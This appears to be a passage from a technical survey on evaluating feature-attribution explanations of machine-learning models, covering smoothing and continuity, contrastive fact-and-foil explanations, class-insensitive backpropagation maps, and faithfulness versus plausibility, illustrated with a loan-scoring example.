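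However, those words came from quite different sentences, so the experiment measured how predictable the attributions are, not whether they are continuous. Attributions can be predictable without being continuous. The max model's gradient jumps, for example, but anyone can learn the rule "the higher rating gets all the credit" and apply it without error. Users seem to need to be able to tell when the explanation will change. If so, adding "but *x*₂ is only 0.01 behind" to the first applicant's explanation would help more than removing the jump.

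### Averaging over nearby inputs

The standard way to make the jump disappear is to average the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does:

$$\text{SG}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+z)\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where σ sets the typical size of the noise in each feature. With σ = 0.1, *x*₁ stays ahead in 52.8% of the first applicant's noisy copies, so the averaged gradient is (0.528, 0.472). The second applicant gets (0.472, 0.528). The ratio falls from 100 to 5.6.

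*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that this works for any model with a limited gradient. If *G* is the largest gradient, the paper bounds SmoothGrad's ratio by *G*/(2σ), however many features there are. The max model slightly exceeds that bound, with a ratio of up to 0.56/σ where *G* is 1, so the factor of 2 looks like a slip. A bound of *G*/σ is safe, and it still means that more noise gives smoother explanations. The paper also proves that a simplified LIME, which fits a straight-line model to copies with the same noise, approaches SmoothGrad's attributions as the number of copies grows.

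The guarantee holds only for the exact average, which software can only estimate. Each noisy copy of the first applicant gives a gradient of either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the sampling error is the same as for random feature orders in the last section. With 100 copies, this error is 0.05, nearly as large as the true difference of 0.056 between the two applicants. With averaging, the method no longer gives the same answer every time.

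Averaging also makes the explanation less faithful. The first applicant's *x*₂ now gets almost half the credit, although no change smaller than 0.01 in that rating affects the score. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad explanations can become less faithful as they become more robust. They argue that this trade-off holds for any model and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods on four types of network. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, find the same pattern for a different kind of stability. Stronger smoothing makes heatmaps depend less on the randomness of training but moves them further from the plain gradient.

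Yeh and colleagues had seemed to show the opposite. They measured infidelity, the average squared error when someone uses the attributions to predict how much a substantial change to the input will change the output. On handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, max-sensitivity fell by about half, from 1.16 to 0.59, while infidelity barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.24.

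The max model shows how both findings can be true. If we raise or lower the first applicant's ratings one at a time by 0.005, the plain gradient predicts all four results exactly, while the averaged gradient gets each one wrong by about half the size of the change. If the changes are 0.1 instead, the plain gradient predicts that raising *x*₂ will do nothing, but the score rises by 0.09. Over these four larger changes, the mean squared error is 0.0041 for the plain gradient and 0.0020 for the averaged one. Smoothing helps with changes about as large as the noise and hurts with much smaller ones. Ye and Farnia compared the smoothed heatmap with the plain gradient, which describes the smallest possible changes, so smoothing could only increase the measured error. Yeh and colleagues tested large changes and used modest smoothing.

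Whether smoothing makes an explanation less faithful therefore depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. The averaged gradient is more useful than the exact one to an applicant who can realistically improve a rating by 0.1, but not to someone who wants to know what determined the score of 1.00.

Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable*, propose taking the median of the noisy explanations instead of the mean, because a few extreme values don't affect it. Their method also gives a confidence interval for each feature. In their tests it was more stable than SmoothGrad, affected faithfulness at the original input only slightly, and helped to restore sensible heatmaps after an attack. On the max model, the median does not remove the jump. Since *x*₁ is ahead in slightly more than half of the first applicant's copies, its median gradient is 1 for the first applicant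 and 0 for the second. But with 100 copies, the interval would usually run from 0 to 1. That would be a useful warning that the explanation is about to change, which a plain average doesn't give.

### Smoothing the model instead

The averaged gradient is also the exact gradient of a different model, whose output is the average of *f* over the noisy copies. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, 2025) describes SmoothGrad this way, as a method that creates a smoother surrogate for the network and so trades some faithfulness for simplicity. For the first applicant, the surrogate's score is 1.05 instead of 1.00.

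If the bank used the surrogate to make its decisions, the averaged gradient would be perfectly faithful. But the surrogate might decide differently from the original model for applicants near the cut-off. Tan and Tian prove that smoothing a non-robust model in this way makes its explanations strictly more robust, and that a model that is already robust gives robust explanations without smoothing. Retraining can have a similar effect. Yeh and colleagues report that adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to fool it, made gradient explanations both less sensitive and more faithful.

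Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, smooth the model to guarantee a different property, stability. They call an explanation stable if adding more features to the selected ones doesn't change the prediction. In their example, a network classifies a photograph as a goldfish and still does so when given only the quarter of the picture that SHAP ranks highest, but adding one more patch changes the answer to "axolotl". Stability differs from continuity as the two formulas define it, because it compares predictions on different parts of one picture rather than explanations of different pictures.

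Their method hides features at random, keeping each with probability λ, and averages the network's predictions over many such copies. If the smoothed model gives its top class a probability of *p*₁ and the runner-up *p*₂ when it sees only the selected features, the prediction is certain to survive the addition of up to

$$\frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

further features. Suppose the picture consists of 64 patches and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. With λ = ¼, the formula gives 1.6, so the guarantee covers one extra patch. With λ = ⅛ it covers three, but then the network has to classify copies in which seven patches out of eight are hidden. Xue and colleagues report that the loss of accuracy was small in their experiments. The guarantees are still modest compared with the number of patches, and an explanation that selects the whole picture would satisfy the definition trivially.

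### Everyday reliability, and what it belongs to

Both formulas at the start of this section look for the worst nearby input. That is the right test if someone might be attacking the explanation, but it can give a harsh verdict on a method that almost always behaves well. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise*, propose a score for ordinary conditions, the Explanation Reliability Index. It uses the average change in the explanation, Δ, under small random changes that nobody chose in order to cause trouble:

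$$\text{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

A score of 1 means that the explanation never changes. For the first applicant under the max model, with noise of σ = 0.1, the gradient flips in 47% of the copies and changes by 1.414 each time, so Δ = 0.67 and the score is 0.60. Fel and colleagues' MeGe score has the same form.

Beyond testing noise in the input, the index has separate versions for when two features carry the same information (such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit), when the developers update the model, when the data shift, and when an input changes over time. An overall score can combine them, which seems useful for monitoring a system in service, but it can hide which kind of change caused a problem. The Rashomon objection from the last section also applies to the version for model updates.

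Sengupta and colleagues found widespread failures among popular attribution methods. Measures of statistical dependence, such as mutual information, scored consistently higher, but this is weak evidence that they explain better. As the researchers acknowledge, mutual information describes the relationship between a feature and the output over a whole dataset rather than explaining individual cases. It doesn't respond to a small change in one input, so it has the same advantage on that test as an explanation that never changes. They present the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness, and it would be misleading without them.

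In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that statements based on a score like this, such as "this model has reliable explanations", make no sense unless they name the explanation method. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and COVID-19, and compared heatmaps from before and after the final stage of training, called fine-tuning. To keep changes in accuracy from affecting the comparison, they used only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. Their score is the share of the highlighted area that the two heatmaps have in common.

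| Network | LayerCAM heatmaps | Grad-CAM++ heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with one heatmap method and DenseNet201 with the other. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which is too strong, since ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods. The experiment tracks the same images across a change in the network, so it doesn't measure continuity between similar inputs.

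Their argument also applies to continuity, because the ratio depends on both the model and the explanation method. For the max model, the gradient has a ratio of 100 between the two applicants, and the Shapley values have a ratio of 1. If the bank instead scored applicants by the sum of the ratings, the gradient would be (1, 1) for everyone and its ratio would be 0.

Elangovan and Ting say developers who submit medical systems to regulators should name the explanation method they used and check any general claim of stability with several methods. Otherwise a developer could report the 0.777 for InceptionV3 and leave out the 0.643. The gap is even wider for COVID-19 images, where the same network scores 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

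## Contrastivity: why this outcome rather than another

Contrastivity is about whether an explanation shows why the model produced one outcome rather than another. An applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan usually has an approval in mind, but an explanation may not address that alternative. Consistency and continuity are about what happens to an explanation when someone reruns the method, retrains the model or slightly changes the input.

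### Fact and foil

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that that was where the money was. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) point out in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* that this explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, while the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks at all. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

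In the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen's account, a why-question has three parts: a topic, such as "the bank refused Ann a car loan"; a contrast class, which is the topic together with the alternatives the questioner has in mind; and a standard for what counts as a relevant answer. If Ann asks why the bank refused her the loan, the answer depends on whether she is contrasting the refusal with an approval, with the bank refusing Bob instead, or with the bank refusing her a mortgage.

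Peter Lipton proposed in "Contrastive Explanation" (1990) that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller illustrates this difference condition in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) with Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. Being hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because it would explain either action.

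Miller's survey brought this idea into AI. He argued from research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science that people mostly ask why one thing happened instead of another, often because they expected the other. The foil therefore shows what the questioner doesn't understand. A contrastive answer is also usually easier to produce than a complete one because it can leave out every cause that the fact and the foil share, which is a big advantage when explaining a network of 50 million parameters.

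The main objection is that some why-questions have no foil. Miller reports the view that a person who asks about a plain fact may want the unbroken chain of causes that led to it. An auditor reconstructing how the bank's program arrived at a score of 1 seems to want this. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, cite the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could handle the contrast anyway. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, argues that the dispute over scientific explanations is merely linguistic.

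Some experimental evidence supports the objection. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, asked people to mark the words in 100 short biographies that explained the person's occupation, with and without naming an alternative occupation. The two sets of markings largely agreed, as did the contrastive and non-contrastive explanations computed from language models. The team concluded that people don't necessarily explain contrastively. However, marking words is a coarse way of giving a reason. Someone might mark "patients" in both conditions but explain its relevance differently in each.

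Judging explanation methods doesn't require settling whether every why-question has a foil. A refused applicant clearly has one, and an explanation that ignores it is worse for that applicant, though no worse for the auditor.

### Naming what made the difference

Contrastivity can require the content of an explanation to state what made the difference between fact and foil. For the refused applicant from the first section, rated 1 for income and 3 for payment history, the difference is income, which would have to be £45,000 instead of £30,000. The fifteen years without a missed payment would be the same under both outcomes, so they don't explain why the applicant was refused rather than accepted.

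Counterfactual explanations try to find this difference by searching for a changed input *c*. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the usual formula:

$$\arg\min_{c}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(c)-T)^2 + d(c,x)$$

The foil is represented by *T*, the output that the changed input *c* should have. The search increases the weight λ until *f*(*c*) reaches *T*, while the distance *d* keeps *c* close to the real input. This closeness fits Lipton's view that a contrastive question only makes sense when fact and foil have largely similar histories. With *T* = 1.5, the bank's cut-off, the search changes the applicant's ratings from (1, 3) to (1.5, 3).

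A counterfactual can still explain a different contrast from the one a person asked about. Buçinca and colleagues note in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) that people often confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations. Suppose the bank sends applicants who score between 1.2 and 1.5 to a loan officer. The smallest change that alters the outcome is then an income of £36,000, which would lead to an interview, not a loan. That explains why the bank refused the applicant rather than referring the case, but the applicant asked why it did not approve the loan. Buçinca and colleagues say the distinction between the two kinds of explanation is less clear when there are only two outcomes.

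Feature attributions can meet the same demand if the baseline represents the foil, as the accepted borrower did in the first section. If the baseline is an applicant who has nothing, they instead explain why the score is 1 rather than 0, which few refused applicants would ask.

### Different explanations for different outcomes

A weaker requirement, called discriminativeness, is that explanations for different outcomes must differ. An image classifier scores each class, so a user can ask a method to explain the "cat" score and then the "dog" score for the same photograph. A discriminative method returns a different heatmap for each.

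A method can easily satisfy contrastivity, by producing different maps for different classes, without explaining anything. For example, an edge detector ignores the network, but if we add a white square to its output in a position that depends on the class, the maps for "cat" and "dog" will differ. Neither map contains any information about why the network preferred one class to the other.

The usual scores for discriminativeness are vulnerable to this trick. The simplest is the distance between the explanations for classes *a* and *b*, averaged over many inputs:

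$$D = \|e_a(x) - e_b(x)\|$$

A brighter square gives a higher score. Another approach is to train a second model to guess the class from the explanation alone and use its accuracy as the score. The square would score well here too, because its position always reveals the class. Even without the square, if the explanation consists of patches cut from the photograph, the second model may recognise a cat in them whether or not the first model used those patches.

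The painted edge detector does fail a third test, in which the researcher asks for an explanation of a class for which the picture contains no evidence. On a photograph of a cat, the map for "aeroplane" should be empty. But a method that always returns an empty map would pass. The edge detector would also pass if its designer made it return an empty map whenever the network gives the class a low probability. This version passes all three tests, yet it uses nothing from the network except its output, which the user already knows.

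The emptiness test can also wrongly penalise good methods. A map that includes evidence against a class may correctly highlight the cat's fur as a reason for the low "aeroplane" score. And if the software scales each map so that its brightest pixel is white, even faint noise will look like strong evidence.

### Methods that give every class the same map

Failing these tests can be more informative than passing them. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that, for some popular methods, the choice of class barely changes the explanation map in a deep network.

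The methods in question start at the output for one class and pass "relevance" backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Under what is known as the *z*⁺ rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units below it according to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix *Z*⁺ that has no negative entries. For class *k*, the map is

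$$e_k(x) = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, v_k$$

where *v*ₖ picks out the class. Everything before *v*ₖ is the same for all classes.

Sixt and colleagues show that as such a chain gets longer, the product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, *c*γᵀ. Multiplying that by any vector *v* gives (γᵀ*v*)*c*, which is the fixed pattern *c* times a number. The class can only change the number, and software removes the number when it scales the map. (The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is all zeros and no two columns are at right angles.)

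A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix:

$$Z^+ = \begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Relevance starts at (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog".

| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

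Each layer mixes the two units with positive weights, so both results lie between the matrix's columns. The next layer mixes them again, and the range of possible directions shrinks. Negative entries in the matrix could push the results apart again.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect. For one photograph and a standard image network, they compared the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" under a version of LRP that uses the *z*⁺ rule. After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the total difference was 0.000371. They then compared maps for the correct class and a random class on 200 photographs, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. The affected methods' maps also barely changed when the team randomised the network's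 later layers, a test that the next section covers.

The proof covers only methods that use the *z*⁺ rule, which include that version of LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation. For several others, such as PatternAttribution, the evidence is empirical. Another version of LRP, which is equivalent to gradient-times-input in ordinary ReLU networks, doesn't have the problem, and neither do integrated gradients, LIME or SHAP. DeepLIFT avoids it because positive and negative contributions can influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that feature, DeepLIFT's maps converged too. DeepLIFT passes this test but fails implementation invariance.

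Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the standard image collections show one object per picture. If a picture shows only a cat, a map of the cat looks right whatever class the user asked about. Some developers who did notice tried to fix their methods by subtracting the map for the other classes, but Sixt and colleagues found that this did not solve the underlying problem. If the two maps are nearly the same, subtraction mostly magnifies the small difference between them, which makes the result look more class-specific than it is.

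*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more charitably, arguing that they show the input information the network uses in its decision and that people go wrong by reading them as scores for the inputs. Even if that's right, a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" can't explain why the network chose "cat" rather than "dog".

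### When truthful explanations look alike

However, two identical maps don't always mean that the method has failed. Suppose a network recognises both leopards and jaguars by their spots, and tells them apart by the small dots inside a jaguar's spots. Let *x*₁ = 1 if the animal has spots and *x*₂ = 1 if there are dots inside them. The network computes

$$\text{leopard} = 4x_1 - 2x_2,\qquad \text{jaguar} = 4x_1 + 2x_2$$

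For a photograph of a jaguar, the scores are 2 for "leopard" and 6 for "jaguar". The spots and dots are in the same patch of fur, so a pixel map that adds up their contributions assigns the full score for each class to that patch and 0 to everything else. Both maps are accurate, but after scaling they show the same single bright patch, so the distance between them is 0.

Explaining the difference between the two scores works better. That difference is 4*x*₂, so the dots get all the credit and the shared spots get none, which satisfies Lipton's condition. But a heatmap of this explanation shows the same bright patch as before, because heatmaps show only where the evidence is. The sentence "There are dots inside the spots" would be a better explanation than any of these maps.

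In a model with two classes, the distance score depends on how the software displays the map. The bank's probabilities of granting and refusing a loan add up to 1, so

$$p_0 = 1 - p_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla p_0 = -\nabla p_1$$

In a two-class model, if the gradient for "grant" is 0.2 for income and −0.1 for debt, the gradient for "refuse" is −0.2 for income and 0.1 for debt. With signs, the two explanations are exact opposites and their distance is 0.45. Many heatmaps show only absolute values, which makes both explanations (0.2, 0.1) and their distance 0. The model and method are the same in both cases, and reversing the signs of one signed map gives the other. The discriminativeness score for a two-class model therefore mostly reflects whether the software kept the signs.

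This only applies to probabilities, but many methods explain the raw scores, called logits, that a network converts into probabilities. For example, a network might have the logits *x*₁ + *x*₃ for "grant" and *x*₃ for "refuse", where *x*₁ is the income rating and *x*₃ the size of the loan. Only the difference between the logits affects the probabilities, so the size of the loan has no effect on the decision. Yet the gradient of either logit gives *x*₃ a weight of 1. The two explanations differ, so they pass a test of discriminativeness, but both highlight an irrelevant feature. Explaining the difference between the logits removes *x*₃ from the explanation.

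Honegger's separability axiom is a related demand, but it compares inputs instead of outcomes. It requires that different inputs always get different explanations. Two houses that a model values at the same price, for example, should get different explanations if their features differ. Honegger makes an exception for features that the model ignores. If two card payments differ only in the weather, which a fraud detector doesn't use, they should get the same explanation.

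That exception is too narrow. If the baseline is an applicant with nothing, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the same attributions to our refused applicant and to someone with the same income but sixteen years without a missed payment instead of fifteen. The bank's model uses payment history, but these two people's scores depend only on their income, so giving them the same explanation is correct. Plain gradients break the axiom even more often, since for a model that adds up its features they are the same for every input. Honegger suggests reporting how often a method satisfies the axioms instead of treating them as pass or fail, which makes the occasional exception less of a problem but doesn't help with linear models.

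Separability is generally compatible with continuity, because two explanations can differ by a tiny amount. Near a decision boundary, though, almost identical applicants get opposite outcomes. A later section covers how the two requirements interact in that case.

### Who chooses the foil

People who ask why seldom state their foil, so whoever answers has to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg used 15 very short stories to study how about 200 participants in the United States do this. In one story, Sally opens a window in a hot room, and someone asks why. One group chose what the questioner meant from three options, such as why Sally opened the window rather than turning on the air conditioning. The other groups judged what was likely to happen next, which alternative was most similar to what did happen, or what could have happened instead.

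Answers about what else could have happened predicted the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what was likely to happen next. That question is close to asking for the foil itself, so its higher correlation isn't very surprising. Still, the result suggests that the alternative that was most probable beforehand is a poor default foil. Software that uses the model's second most probable class as the foil has a further problem, because it relies on the model's probabilities rather than the user's expectations.

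Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B chose the most popular human foil in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5, the number expected from guessing. The models had to answer with a single letter, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do if they could reason before answering. Besch and Gerstenberg recommend that people state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question.

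The user's own reasoning can also serve as the foil. Buçinca and colleagues favour this for systems that advise people on decisions. The explanation then explains the difference between the user's reasoning and the system's recommendation, so the system must predict that reasoning correctly.

Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that whoever selects the explanation can use it to discourage people from contesting a decision. A contrastive explanation makes this easy because it leaves out whatever the fact and foil have in common. Suppose a bank scores applicants by their income rating but subtracts 0.5 for anyone from a certain postcode. An applicant from that postcode who earns £45,000 scores 1 and is refused. If the bank compares this applicant with an accepted borrower from the same postcode who earns £60,000, the explanation will mention only income. A comparison with an accepted borrower who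 also earns £45,000 but lives elsewhere would reveal the postcode penalty. Both explanations are true, but only the second gives the applicant grounds for a complaint. Letting applicants choose the comparison makes them much harder to mislead.

### Contrastive explanations of language models

A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from tens of thousands of candidates, so the foil matters even more than it does for a bank with two outcomes. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) gives the example of a speech translation model that translated "curious" as the feminine "curiosa". An ordinary explanation highlights the parts of the recording that contributed to any aspect of the word. An explanation with the masculine form as the foil highlights only the parts that contributed to the choice of gender.

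Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used the same idea to investigate mistakes by small language models. They explained the difference between the logits of the wrong token *t* and a better token *t′*:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(t) - \ell(t')$$

In one case, a model with 0.6 billion parameters was told not to use commas but wrote one where " and" would have worked. The map showed that the word "commas" in the instructions had not made the model less likely to write the comma. The word did have that effect in a larger model from the same family.

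Finding a suitable foil was the hard part. Four language models proposed where each answer first went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. To qualify, the replacement token had to put the answer back on a correct course, and the model had to have given the wrong token a clearly higher probability (Δℓ above 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1). Only about 200 of 926 failures qualified, and the share ranged from 17% on long tasks with tools to 41% on mathematics problems. Even among these, many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. The other failures may have no single token to contrast with an alternative, for instance when an error builds up over several steps.

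The maps seem to capture real influences. Hiding the most important input tokens, about two on average, was enough to make the model abandon the wrong token. This is better evidence than a high score for discriminativeness, because it tests whether the supposed cause changed the output. *CELL your Model* (2024) uses no map and instead edits the prompt until the model gives a contrasting response.

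Models can also give contrastive reasons in words. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between candidates described in short profiles, name the one they had ruled out, and state what its profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

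For the rest, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. One model had ruled out a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi inserted a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film, whereas an irrelevant sentence of similar length had no effect. This experiment applies Lipton's condition, since supplying the missing fact should change the outcome if its absence made the difference.

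Over 387 such items with three models, the missing fact switched the choice to the rejected candidate more often than the irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two sentences switched the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence (95% interval 1.5 to 8.3). But the difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the original three chose from six candidates instead of four.

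The clearest result was that, with six candidates, an irrelevant sentence was more likely to switch a model's choice to the candidate it had named as rejected than to one it hadn't mentioned. The models therefore seem to have been more reliable at naming a real foil, a candidate that a small change could make the winner, than at naming what had counted against it.

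## Faithfulness, and how the lists of criteria overlap

An explanation method can be consistent, continuous and contrastive and still give false explanations. The easiest way to achieve the first two is to ignore the case being explained. Suppose the bank tells every applicant "your income was too low". Rerunning the software, retraining the model or slightly changing the application doesn't change this explanation, so it scores perfectly on consistency and continuity. Dembinsky and colleagues give the similar example of a method that finds the same concept in every input.

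The letter fails a test of contrastivity, because a constant explanation can't differ between outcomes. But a slightly more elaborate fake passes that too. Suppose a program simply returns the applicant's ratings as the attributions, with plus signs if someone asks about a refusal and minus signs if someone asks about an approval:

$$e_{\text{refuse}}(x) = x,\qquad e_{\text{grant}}(x) = -x$$

The bank's score is the lower of the two ratings. Our refused applicant, with ratings of 1 for income and 3 for payment history, would still have scored 1 with a payment rating of 2 or 4. The explanation the applicant receives, that payment history counted three times as much as income, is therefore false.

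The program involves no randomness, so it is repeatable. It never uses the model, so any two models get the same explanation, which satisfies both implementation invariance and agreement across models. The attributions change by exactly as much as the ratings do, so the continuity ratio is 1 everywhere. The explanations for the two outcomes are 6.3 apart, which is a good score for discriminativeness. The program also satisfies Honegger's three axioms, because it gives identical explanations to identical applicants, different explanations to different applicants, and similar explanations to similar applicants.

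Honegger presents the axioms as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation that people can interpret. He also argues that a method can't be accurate if its explanations vary between runs. That is too strict, since a Shapley estimate from 10,000 random orders still varies by about 0.005, which hardly matters. An explanation can also be faithful without having the other properties. The gradient of the max model jumps, so it lacks continuity, and the accurate heatmaps for "leopard" and "jaguar" look the same, so they lack contrastivity.

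The stronger form of contrastivity requires an explanation to name what made the difference between fact and foil, so the explanation has to be right about the model. The fake program fails this requirement because it points the applicant to payment history, and improving that would not lead to a loan. Testing for this form of contrastivity therefore also tests faithfulness, but only on the question of why the model produced the fact rather than the foil.

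### Looking right

Researchers often measure something close to faithfulness instead of faithfulness itself. In the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested plausibility and agreement with the model's outputs most often, and correctness less often.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that a plausible explanation may not reflect the model's reasoning, and that researchers should judge plausibility and faithfulness separately. In the last section's example, a postcode penalty pushed an applicant's score below the cut-off. Many loan officers would find "income too low" a more sensible explanation than "wrong postcode", but it would hide the penalty.

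The same confusion affects scores that compare an explanation with a reference answer, the most widely proposed group in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, with 119 publications. Sometimes researchers generate artificial data in which only one feature can separate the classes. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, the classes are artificial flowers that differ in colour, so a good heatmap should highlight the coloured area. This comparison does test faithfulness, provided the model has learned the intended rule, and the model's accuracy gives some indication of whether it has.

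In other cases, people mark the parts of a picture or text that they consider relevant. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that scores based on such markings tend to reflect plausibility. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap will get a low score because people marked the boat. A heatmap that always highlights the centre may score well.

Subhash and colleagues don't think plausibility should count as a property of explanations. They argue that if an explanation looks implausible because the method is at fault, it is unfaithful, and a test of faithfulness should detect that. If the model is at fault, the explanation has succeeded by exposing the problem. They also reject convincingness, because persuading people is a different task from helping them understand a model.

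Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility as a criterion because people find explanations easier to interpret and accept when they match expectations. This seems a good reason to prefer the more plausible of two equally faithful explanations. It doesn't justify scoring explanations on plausibility alone, because the bank's explanation would then score higher for leaving out the postcode.

### Matching the model's outputs

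Many papers use the word "fidelity" for the share of inputs on which a stand-in model and the original make the same decision. Nauta and colleagues argue that this does not measure correctness, because the stand-in may reach the same decisions in a different way. In the earlier bank example, customers have home insurance exactly when they have a mortgage. If the bank's network uses only the mortgage and a stand-in decision tree uses only the insurance, the two agree on every record. The tree gets a perfect fidelity score even though it wrongly shows the decisions as based on insurance.

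Anders and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2020. According to Nauta and colleagues, they showed that for any classifier one can construct another that gives the same output for all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps. The mortgage example shows how this is possible. Again let *x*₁ stand for the mortgage and *x*₂ for the insurance, and compare the model *f* = *x*₁ with

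$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

In the bank's records *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal, so the added term is 0 and *g* agrees with *f* for every customer, whatever the value of *c*. But the gradient of *g* is (1 + *c*, −*c*). With *c* = 0 it is (1, 0), with *c* = −1 it is (0, 1), and with *c* = 5 it is (6, −5). The two numbers can be any pair that adds up to 1. Their sum is fixed because the records show what happens when both features change together. In photographs, thousands of pixels vary together, so anyone who wants to manipulate the heatmap has far more freedom.

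A bank could exploit this to deceive an auditor by altering the model until the attributions no longer point to the postcode, without changing any of its decisions.

The gradient still describes the altered model accurately. With *c* = 5, a customer who had a mortgage but no insurance would score 6. The theorem therefore shows that a model's outputs on the available data don't determine the right explanation. It doesn't show that the explanation method is at fault.

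It also suggests that tests of stand-in models would be better if they included inputs that break the pattern in the data, such as a customer with a mortgage and no insurance, on whom the tree and the network disagree. If a stand-in matched the network on every possible input, the two would be the same function, and only someone interested in the internal mechanism could still object to the explanation. However, such inputs can be unrealistic, which is also a problem for scores based on deleting features.

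### Five lists compared

Nauta and colleagues group their twelve properties by whether they concern an explanation's content, presentation or user. The content properties are correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and the complexity of the features. The presentation properties are the explanation's size, its format and whether it includes a measure of its certainty. The user properties are whether the explanation is relevant to users, fits what they believe and lets them interact with it.

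Dembinsky and colleagues reduce the list to seven criteria. Parsimony and plausibility concern how people understand an explanation, while coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency are technical. Dembinsky and colleagues leave out properties such as format and interactivity, which they don't think researchers can measure without users.

Subhash and colleagues list only four criteria: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity. An explanation method is homogeneous if its explanations are equally good for different groups of people, for example equally faithful for men and women. Nauta and colleagues treat fairness as outside their scope, as do Dembinsky and colleagues.

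Honegger's three axioms don't include faithfulness. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec list four properties of explanation methods and nine of individual explanations.

| List | Consistency | Continuity | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | "Consistency": repeatability, implementation invariance and some agreement across models | "Continuity" | "Contrastivity" |
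| Dembinsky and colleagues | "Consistency": repeatability only | "Continuity", including resistance to attacks | Part of "plausibility" |
| Subhash and colleagues | No separate heading | "Robustness" or "sensitivity" | Not listed |
| Honegger | "Identity": repeatability | "Stability" | "Separability", for different inputs |
| Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec | "Consistency": agreement across models; repeatability is part of "stability" | "Stability" | Not listed |

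"Consistency" is the most confusing term. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec use it for exactly what Dembinsky and colleagues exclude, and Honegger uses "explanation consistency" for all three axioms together.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, use "consistency" in yet another sense. They require that if a feature makes at least as much difference to one model as to another, whichever other features are present, its attribution must be at least as high for the first model. Subhash and colleagues class this as a kind of faithfulness. Exact Shapley values meet the requirement, but KernelSHAP's estimates of them vary between runs. A software company could therefore be right to advertise SHAP as consistent in Lundberg and Lee's sense, and a customer who got different results for the same applicant on a second run could be right to call it inconsistent.

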